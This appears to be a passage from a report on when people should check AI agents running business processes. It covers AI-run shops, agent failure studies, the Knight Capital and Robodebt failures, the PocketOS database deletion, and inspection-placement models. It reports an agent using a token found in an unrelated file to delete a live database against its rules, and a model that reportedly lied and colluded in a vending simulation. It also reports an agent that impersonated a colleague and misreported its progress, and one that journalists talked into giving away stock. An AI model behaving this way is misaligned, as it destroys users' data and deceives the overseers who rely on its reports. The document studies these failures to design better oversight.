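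Friendly customers may also have made the shop look safer than it was. Anthropic later let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists persuaded the agent to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A company whose agent deals with the public should expect some customers to try the same.

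Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, on the premise that no person makes the decisions, though in practice people still make some. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports on Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna received $100,000 and was told to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

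Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The approval gate kept the agent from dismissing anyone on its own, as intended. But a gate can only stop an action that the agent proposes, and for months Luna proposed nothing. The same could happen in a payments office if an agent failed to chase a refund from a supplier. There would be no payment to approve, and the money would never arrive.

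At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the staff knew enough to reject the AI agent's bad orders, but apparently saw them only after it had placed them. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using a high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

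Andon Market had not made a profit by August 2026. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports from SFGATE and IEEE Spectrum, says the shop had $60,000 left in September. The SFGATE reporter complained that people still had to confirm Luna's decisions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that working there was almost like running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Even so, Andon Labs has begun offering its platform to other organisations that want an agent to run them.

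### Longer runs in simulation

Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may well manage a shop better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business and ranks models by the money they have at the end. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came next with about $11,200, then Claude Opus 4.7 with about $10,900. The difference between the two Claude models is well within the variation between runs.

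These results show that models can keep a simple business going for a long time without help, but not that a company would approve of their methods. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded while achieving a high score. A manager who reviewed only the monthly profit would have seen nothing wrong. The simulation also rewards the total at the end of the year, so one bad purchase may hardly matter if the others go well, whereas a payments office has to get each case right.

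The length of a run matters because mistakes tend to start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical failure, the first error came 18% of the way through, and about two-thirds of the run passed before the failure became visible. In a 50-step run, the first error would come at about step 9 and the failure would become visible at about step 42. An agent that pays suppliers could send several payments in between.

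In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one example, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who checked after 20 turns would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

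Wang and colleagues used Claude to read and label the runs, which mostly involved answering questions through web research. They studied only failures, so the figures don't measure how often agents go wrong. But the figures suggest that a company gains more from checking an agent's assumptions early than from giving its final message the same check. If an agent has mistaken one supplier for another, a reviewer can easily correct the mistake before the agent starts matching invoices.

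### Whether the remaining checks prevent harm

A person's presence in the process is much easier to measure than their effect. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and the user refuses 30, which matches the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. If ten of the requests were dangerous, the approval rate would be the same whether the user had refused all ten or none.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", where they stop paying close attention. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation. The 97% approval rate is consistent with its argument, but could also mean that nearly all the requests were safe.

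Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. Among those with the automated check, 2.4% did. This is a reason to doubt that manual approval is safer, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Users could choose between the two, and people doing riskier jobs may have preferred to approve each action themselves. Flagged sessions are also not typical, and an AI model graded the harm.

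For business processes such as claims and payments, the usage data leave out the numbers a company most needs: how many wrong cases reached a reviewer, how many of those the reviewer stopped, and how many never reached a reviewer. Pan and colleagues asked developers how their systems worked but did not audit the systems. Anthropic can see a tool call that sends a payment, but usually not whether the money went to the right supplier.

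## What happened when no person owned the whole process?

Usage data can show how often people step in, but little about what happens when nobody does. Investigators of a particular failure can often learn more, including who received a warning and who had the power to act on it. Three failures are well documented: a morning of share trading at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme of 2015 to 2019, and the deletion of a database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026.

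Only the PocketOS failure involved an AI agent. Knight and the Australian government used software with fixed rules, but in both organisations several groups looked after parts of an automated process, as they might with an agent. We can't tell from these three cases how often a process with no owner fails. People investigated them because they went badly, and hardly anyone writes up a process that had no owner and ran without trouble.

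### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software received 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

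The fault was in a program called a router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might send orders for 300, 300 and 400, and it has to stop once it has bought them all. An old function called Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

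In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. That was safe only if the new code replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but there were none for the router.

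The first warning came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of employees. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Somebody who remembered that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier might have wondered why the router was trying to use it. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC does not report how many other automatic emails the group received, so it is hard to judge how much these would have stood out.

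When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their risk-monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

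Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old code on those servers too, making the problem worse.

Anyone with the authority to disconnect the router could have limited the loss without understanding the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic stop would have been much faster than a person. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, so its position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Software that enforced the account's $2 million limit might have stopped the orders almost at once.

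Several groups shared responsibility for these controls. Technicians installed the code, the compliance department wrote a description of the firm's controls, a supervisory group reviewed the controls, and a senior person in the relevant business unit approved that group's work. Each could do the job as they understood it without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and according to the SEC, none of the reviews considered this.

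Yet Knight's controls did have an owner on paper. The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, believing that Knight complied, but none of the nine signatures revealed the gap in the controls.

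Knight had a smaller failure ten months earlier, in October 2011. It used test data for a weekend disaster drill, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to quote prices to the market. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that desk's system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It did not add the desk to its written description of controls until July 2012. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred. This is perhaps the best evidence that Knight lacked an effective process owner, because each group could repair its own part but nobody had the job of asking whether the same thing might happen elsewhere.

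Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

### Robodebt and the missing compliance officers

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with the figures their employers had given the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further, and each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person, and if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Only then might the department demand money back. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces this account from the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the Robodebt scheme.

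Robodebt removed most of this work. The department proposed to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as before, and expected most to go through online without an officer's involvement. The software treated the tax figure as correct unless the person could disprove it. If they didn't respond, or their explanation wasn't accepted, the software divided the income evenly across the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

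Averaging is a poor way to calculate a benefit that depends on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, then claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. The software spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. A compliance officer who called the employer would have learned when the job ended.

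People could still object, but the department made this difficult. It left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Others had moved and never received the letter. Some correctly confirmed the annual figure without being warned that the software would then average it.

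Responsibility was divided too. DHS devised and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) had the expertise in welfare law and policy, and its minister took the proposal to a Cabinet committee. Outside both departments, a tribunal heard appeals and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated complaints about the government.

There were warnings before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), DHS analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That year, DSS lawyers also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that the inquiry found no evidence that DHS received this advice at the time.

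The strongest argument for blaming the split between departments is that one was designing the process while the other held a legal opinion that could have ended it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that DHS was reluctant to share information about the proposal. It recommended that the two departments consult each other and disclose legal advice wherever their work overlaps.

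But the split explains much less of what happened after January 2015, when DSS told DHS about its objections. In February, a document for ministers stated that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, officials had rewritten the proposal for Cabinet to omit averaging and state that no new law was necessary. The committee approved it on 25 March.

Further warnings followed, and they reached people with increasing power to act on them:

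| When | Warning | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a trial did not respond, so averaging would apply to most cases | DHS managers | Drafted a note to the head of the department, then did not send it |
| Early 2016 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned that the process could not collect the information needed to work out a debt | Her supervisor, a help desk and two directors | Carried on; she wrote to the head of the department a year later |
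| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported wrong debts, and a national welfare body explained the fault with averaging | Ministers and senior officials | Defended the scheme and made it easier to use |
| March 2017 | The appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | DHS's appeals managers and, by May, its chief lawyer | Did not appeal, but kept using averaging |

The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at the beginning of 2017. By then the software was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as compliance officers had once handled in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The government instead continued the scheme until November 2019, shortly after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging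 were unlawful.

The loss was far larger than Knight's. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. By July 2017, the minister for human services knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed.

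Robodebt went wrong even with people in the process. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who summed up the inquiry's message as, roughly, that the process needed a person. But the first version of the scheme had people in it, and Services Australia, the successor to DHS, lists it as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the tax that employers deduct from pay). Staff handled these cases while the online system was being developed, and the use of averaging still rose dramatically. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the averaging calculation, and the department went on raising unlawful debts. The old compliance officers had been useful because they could ask an employer for evidence and drop the case, whereas a person who only applies the averaging rule by hand will reach the same wrong answer as the software.

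A Cabinet committee also had to approve the scheme. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, describes how the committee worked. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in a single portfolio's submission. Ministers met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and relied on short summaries, usually with little regard to the attached documents. Their approval therefore depended on a description written by people who wanted the proposal to pass. The two inquiries disagree about Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why the need for a new law had disappeared, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it reasonable for him to trust his department's assurance.

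The later inquiry also weakens "nobody owned it" as an explanation of Robodebt. It found that a general manager at DHS intentionally misled DSS about averaging in 2015, and that a deputy secretary at DSS intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both serious corrupt conduct but did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. A single owner might have closed the gap between the departments, but an owner under the same pressure to deliver savings, and as willing to hide the legal problem, could have produced much the same result.

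The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought competent, independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. The people who had promised the savings also told Cabinet that the scheme was lawful. A payments office segregates duties to avoid a similar problem, so that the employee who orders goods does not also certify their delivery.

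### PocketOS and a password in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* entry), the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The agent was doing a routine programming job, not running a rental business, but the rental companies depended on the data.

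The next day, before anyone knew whether the data could be saved, the company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account.

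The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which Railway's system carried out in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old.

No warning reached anyone in time. Knight's staff had an hour and a half before the market opened, and then 45 minutes of trading, in which to act. At PocketOS, a person could realistically have prevented the deletion only earlier, when Crane created the token and left it in a file, or when Railway decided that its system would carry out such a command immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but that could only help with recovery.

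By Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild three months of reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept charging them.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Neither company has published what the disruption cost.

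PocketOS's recovery also depended on what the agent happened to delete. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased the contents of a live database asked for the same kind of rescue. A reply called the two situations very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with similar access at another company might delete data that can't be recovered.

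Railway and Crane disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens and didn't warn how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that its set-up process made the broadest kind easiest to create. They may both be partly right. The narrower tokens work in fewer places, but Abdelwahab describes none that allows changes to web addresses while blocking deletions. Still, a token that worked only in the test environment would probably have protected the live data.

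The missing delay is less disputed. If Crane had deleted the volume by hand in Railway's dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and Crane could have cancelled. The agent used an older interface meant for programs, where the deletion took effect immediately. Railway had built the delay into the dashboard, where it expected people to make deletions. It has since applied the delay to both routes and to the backups.

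Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken rules against destructive actions. The guess fits the events, but the agent wrote this explanation only after Crane asked for one, so it is weak evidence of the cause. It does confirm that written rules alone were not enough to prevent the deletion.

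### Separating a missing owner from other causes

Each failure had several causes, and a better process owner would not have dealt with all of them. The table separates four causes: no effective owner, no gate at the step that caused the damage, too much access, and an ordinary mistake.

| Failure | Owner | Missing gate | Excessive access | Ordinary mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's test data, 2011 | Desk absent from the firm's description of controls | Nobody checked the data before trading resumed | None reported | The desk kept using test data |
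| Knight's router, 2012 | Chief executive on paper; several groups in practice | No second technician and no automatic stop | The router could trade far beyond the account's limit | A technician missed one server |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Divided between two departments, but senior people could have stopped it | No officer had to obtain evidence before a debt | Not a main cause | Staff at first misread the law on averaging |
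| PocketOS, 2026 | The founder | Railway deleted the volume at once | The token opened the whole account | The agent appears to have confused test and live data |

One way to weigh these causes is to imagine adding one missing safeguard and changing nothing else. At Knight, a second technician who compared the eight servers would probably have found the old code. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the event. A second check can fail too, as Citibank's mistaken payments in 2020 showed, but this one would have been easy because the servers were supposed to match.

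The ownership explanation is weakest for PocketOS. Crane ran the company, had created the token and answered to the customers, so a clearer owner would have added little. But he did not know how much the token could do, and he had no control over how Railway's system responded to it. Either a narrower token or a 48-hour delay would probably have saved the database, even if the agent had made the same mistake.

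For Robodebt, the equivalent safeguard would have been a legal opinion that DHS could not write or suppress. Assigning an officer to each debt again would also have prevented many of the errors, but only if the officer had the old power to seek evidence. Excessive access had little to do with this failure, because the software did what its designers intended.

The ownership explanation fits Knight best. The missed server was an ordinary mistake and the lack of a second check was a missing gate, but neither explains what happened in October 2011. After that loss, someone responsible for the whole path from a customer's order to the market could have asked which other systems might send orders by mistake. The chief executive was formally responsible for the controls but received a report written by people who had each considered only part of them. A process owner needs the time and knowledge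 to follow the process, as well as formal responsibility for it.

After any failure, one can claim that a better owner would have prevented it, and no evidence could disprove the claim. It is more useful to ask whether one person had the warning while another had the power to stop the process. At Knight, the people who received the emails were apparently not the people who watched the positions grow, and neither group had a rule for disconnecting the router. In the Australian government, this split lasted about two months, from November 2014 to January 2015, when DSS had the legal advice and DHS had the project. By 2017 the split was gone, because the head of DHS and two ministers had heard the main objections, and they carried on anyway.

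The same question has no simple answer for PocketOS, because the knowledge and the power were in different companies. Railway knew that commands from programs took effect at once, but Crane, by his own account, did not know that his token could send such a command. A process owner at PocketOS could not have changed Railway's software, but could have kept a recent copy of the data with another provider and searched for stray passwords before letting an agent read the company's files.

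A business that hands a process to an agent may face this problem more often than Knight did. To pay one invoice, an agent might use a supplier database, an email service and a bank's payment system, each run by a different company with its own rules about confirmation and delay. A finance manager who tests these safeguards by clicking through the screens would learn little about what happens when the agent sends the same instruction directly. At PocketOS, a person using the screens would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent's command took effect immediately.

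Agents also differ from the fixed software in the two older failures. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission describing the Robodebt software as "extremely rigid" and unable to go beyond its coded rules. An agent asked to collect debts might have noticed that a woman's job had ended in the middle of the year and contacted her employer. It might also have averaged income in some cases and not in others, which would have made the fault harder to find. Robodebt's critics could point to one rule and show it was wrong for everyone with irregular work.

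Inaction can also go unnoticed when ownership is unclear, as it did for months with the late employee at Andon Market. A second technician, a narrower token and a 48-hour delay all apply to actions the software takes. To catch its failure to act, someone has to know what should have happened by now and be responsible for checking.

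## Which steps should wait for a person?

A company that has a person check everything an agent does will save little by using the agent, so it has to choose which steps to check. It can decide partly by weighing the time a check takes, and the good work it sometimes delays, against the losses it prevents by catching mistakes. Engineers have made this kind of calculation since the 1960s to decide where to put inspectors on a production line, and many of their results apply to office work too.

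### When a check pays for itself

A check on a step pays for itself when:

p × r × S > c + (1 − p) × f × D

The left side is the average saving per case, which is the chance that the case is wrong (p) times the catch rate (r) times the loss avoided by catching the mistake now (S). The catch rate is the share of wrong cases that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The right side is the average cost. Every review costs something (c), and a share of the good cases (f) set off a false alarm, each of which costs money while the case waits (D).

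The table applies the rule to two steps in paying a supplier. All the numbers are invented.

| | Change of bank details | Ledger coding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the case is wrong (p) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Catch rate (r) | 80% | 60% |
| Loss avoided by catching it now (S) | $20,000 | $30 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $6 | $3 |
| False alarms among good cases (f) | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of holding a good case (D) | $25 | $5 |
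| **Average saving per case** | **$80** | **$0.36** |
| **Average cost per case** | **about $6.50** | **about $3.20** |

With these numbers, a person should check every change of bank details but not ordinary ledger coding. This holds even if the estimates are rough. Checking bank details would still be worthwhile if only one change in 2,400 were wrong, or if the reviewer caught only 7% of the wrong ones. Checking ledger coding would be worthwhile only if about 18% or more of the codes were wrong.

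The rule leaves out some costs. It includes delay only when a reviewer wrongly stops a good case, but every case waits at an approval gate. A company whose reviewers have a two-day backlog should add the cost of that wait to c. A reviewer with many more cases to approve may also catch a smaller share of the mistakes, so adding a check in one place can weaken an existing one elsewhere.

S is probably the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what happens later in the process. If somebody would find the mistake next week anyway, catching it today avoids only the extra loss the delay would cause.

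### Lessons from factory inspection

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, looked for the cheapest way to inspect goods on a production line by choosing where to inspect and what share of items to inspect. They showed that the cheapest plan is always extreme. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, a master's thesis at MIT, explains that this means inspecting either every item or none at each point on the line. Costs and savings both rise in proportion to the number of items inspected, so if a check saves more than it costs, checking every item saves the most, and if it loses money, checking none is best.

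This result seems to rule out checking a sample. But it assumes the factory already knows how often each stage goes wrong and can't tell in advance which items are likely to be bad. A company that has just handed a process to an agent may not know the error rates, and it may have some idea which cases look doubtful.

Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming to find the best set of inspections, working backwards from the end of the production line. In a 2011 review of later research, *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono found that dynamic programming was still one of the two most common techniques.

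In an invented example, an agent misreads 4% of invoices and incorrectly matches another 2%. Checking an invoice costs $1 after the agent reads it and $2 before payment. For simplicity, both checks catch every mistake. Correcting a mistake costs $5 at the earlier check and $10 at the later one, and an uncaught mistake costs $200.

The company starts with the check before payment. If nobody has checked the invoices earlier, 6% of them are wrong when they reach this step. Checking costs an average of $2.60 per invoice ($2 plus 6% of $10), while not checking costs $12 (6% of $200), so the company keeps this check. It then considers the earlier check, which would cost $1.20 per invoice and reduce the cost of the later one to $2.20. The total would be $3.40, which is more than $2.60, so the company should skip the earlier check.

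The earlier check costs $1 per invoice but saves only $0.20, because the later check would catch the same mistakes anyway. Correcting them earlier saves $5 each, and they occur on 4% of invoices. The earlier check would be worth having if there were no later check, because it would then prevent a $200 loss on each of those invoices. It would also be worth having if a late correction cost $60 instead of $10, perhaps because the agent had to match everything again.

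Trippi's main example is a line with 48 stages, each of which ruins 2% of the items and gives another 5% a repairable defect. With no inspection, bad items cost about $19,400 per batch of 1,000. A single inspection at the end cut the total to about $4,500. The cheapest plan had four inspections and cost about $3,580, and eight inspections cost only 2% more than that. Moving six inspections around changed the total by less than 0.1%, as long as the spacing stayed roughly even. In this example, having an inspection at all mattered far more than its exact position, and too many inspections were safer than too few.

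The best spacing also depended on the cost of the work. When Trippi made each stage more expensive than the one before, the cheapest plan had 18 inspections, spaced closer together towards the end of the line. The factory saves money by finding a ruined item before doing more expensive work on it. This is a weaker reason for checking an agent that processes invoices. Each run cost $0.28 in the test by Průcha and colleagues, so an agent that carries on with a hopeless invoice wastes only a few cents.

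Trippi assumed that inspectors never miss a defect. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, extended the backward calculation to inspectors who make mistakes. The best policy usually still had a single threshold, with inspection on one side and no inspection on the other. They also found exceptions, so a company can't assume there is always a single error rate at which a check becomes worthwhile.

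Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, compared inspectors whose error rate is constant with inspectors whose performance varies. Under certain conditions, the constant error rate strongly affected how many inspections a factory should have and where. Variation in performance made very little difference. If the same is true of an office, a company should care more about a reviewer's average catch rate than about how much that rate varies.

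In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein (1997) applied these methods at a Hewlett-Packard factory that tested every circuit board at all three test stages. Inspection made up about half of manufacturing costs. The cheapest plan dropped the middle test for one type of board, kept only the middle test for another, and dropped the first test for a third. Chevalier and Wein estimated that these changes would cut inspection costs by 20%, 23% and 6.5%, respectively. False alarms were a large part of the problem, since about 55% of the components that failed the first test were good.

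Even with a great deal of data, the best plan could not be calculated in full, because the quality of the boards reaching each test depended on the earlier tests and the factory had only ever tried one arrangement. A company that has always had a clerk check every invoice has the same problem, because its records don't show what would happen without the clerk. Hewlett-Packard used a simplified model for about two years, until changes in its products made it obsolete. With agents this could happen sooner, since a new AI model may change the error rate at every step at once.

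### Spacing reviews over a long task

Factory models count defects, but an agent writing a long report can gradually drift from what the person wanted. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, asked when a person should review such work if they have time to do so only a few times. In their model, the agent works through a fixed number of stages without fully knowing what the person wants. At each review, the person reads all the work so far and gives feedback, which the agent uses to revise all of it. The aim is to minimise the final error plus a penalty for reviewing.

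The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. What the person wants at later stages doesn't depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
2. After a review, the agent's expected error depends only on how many stages have passed since then, wherever in the task the review took place.
3. A review reduces the expected error of each stage since the previous review to a fixed fraction of what it was. This fraction is κ (kappa), so a small κ means an effective review.
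4. The expected error grows with every further stage that the agent completes without a review.
5. A later review costs more than an earlier one, because there is more to read.

Luo and Ding proved that in the cheapest schedule, each gap between reviews is at least as long as the one before it. This includes the stretch before the first review but not the one after the last.

The preference for early reviews comes entirely from the cost of reading. Suppose a schedule has a gap of four stages followed by a gap of two. Swapping them leaves the total error the same, because the schedule still has one gap of each length. But it moves the review between them two stages earlier, when there is less to read, which saves money. If reviewing cost nothing, the gaps would differ by at most one stage. If the cost rises steeply enough from stage to stage, the person should use up all the reviews at the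 start, one after each stage.

Luo and Ding also give an algorithm for finding the schedule. It assumes that the error grows by the same amount at each stage and that the cost of a review is proportional to the number of stages the person reads. The ratio of reading cost to error growth is η (eta). The algorithm starts with a review after each of the first few stages, then adds the remaining stages one at a time wherever they increase the total cost least. Lengthening a reviewed gap to d stages adds κ × d, plus η for every review it delays. Lengthening the unreviewed stretch at the end to d stages adds d.

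Suppose a process has ten stages and three reviews, with κ = 0.5 and little effort needed for reading (η = 0.2). The reviews are initially placed after stages 1, 2 and 3, which leaves seven stages to add. Putting the next stage before the first review would add 1.6 to the total (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3), because it delays all three reviews. Putting it at the end adds only 1, so it goes there. Once all seven stages are added, the reviews come after stages 2, 5 and 8. If reading takes five times as much effort (η = 1), they come after stages 1, 3 and 7.

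Luo and Ding ran two experiments, each with ten stages. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and in the other it built ten web pages. The table gives the average quality score out of ten, with its standard error.

| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Related-work sections | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
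| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Any three reviews were much better than none. For the related-work sections, the five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of one another, too close to tell apart. The late schedule was worse only because it required about 60% more reading than the schedule with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. For the web pages, timing seems to have mattered more, since the late schedule scored more than a point below the best one. But bunching the reviews at the start did no better than doing so near the end.

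The experiments are a weak test of the theorem. Luo and Ding call the schedule with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 "uniform" and contrast it with their principle, but the gaps between its reviews never shrink, so it satisfies the theorem too. The only schedule that doesn't satisfy it is the extreme one, which has no reviews until stage 7. The same experiments also inspired the principle, so they can't confirm it independently.

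An AI model stood in for the human reviewers, with the original section or a design document as its hidden target, and the same model judged the results. Such a reviewer doesn't skim or get tired, and it has an exact target to check the work against.

The way agents fail is better evidence for an early check. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, which typically went wrong less than a fifth of the way through. In 42% of the runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it made something up, such as a fact or a search result. In 13 runs, the problem arose before work began, mostly because a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task.

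They also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough. It would have been in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have gone wrong again. This suggests that an early reviewer should compare the agent's plan with the original request, and that having the agent retry a case often won't fix it. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the tasks with such checks. In 92 of the runs, the agent changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how early mistakes turn into payments.

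### Steps that nobody can undo

Luo and Ding assume that a review improves everything the agent has done since the last one. That is reasonable for an essay or a web page, but a payment can't be revised once it has been made. If the agent pays a supplier at stage 8 of 10, and reviews follow stages 2, 5 and 8, the third review would come just after the money had gone. Luo and Ding also suggest that people may want a final review once the agent has finished, but that would be too late as well. Their total also gives every stage equal weight, whereas in a payments office most of the possible loss comes from one or two steps.

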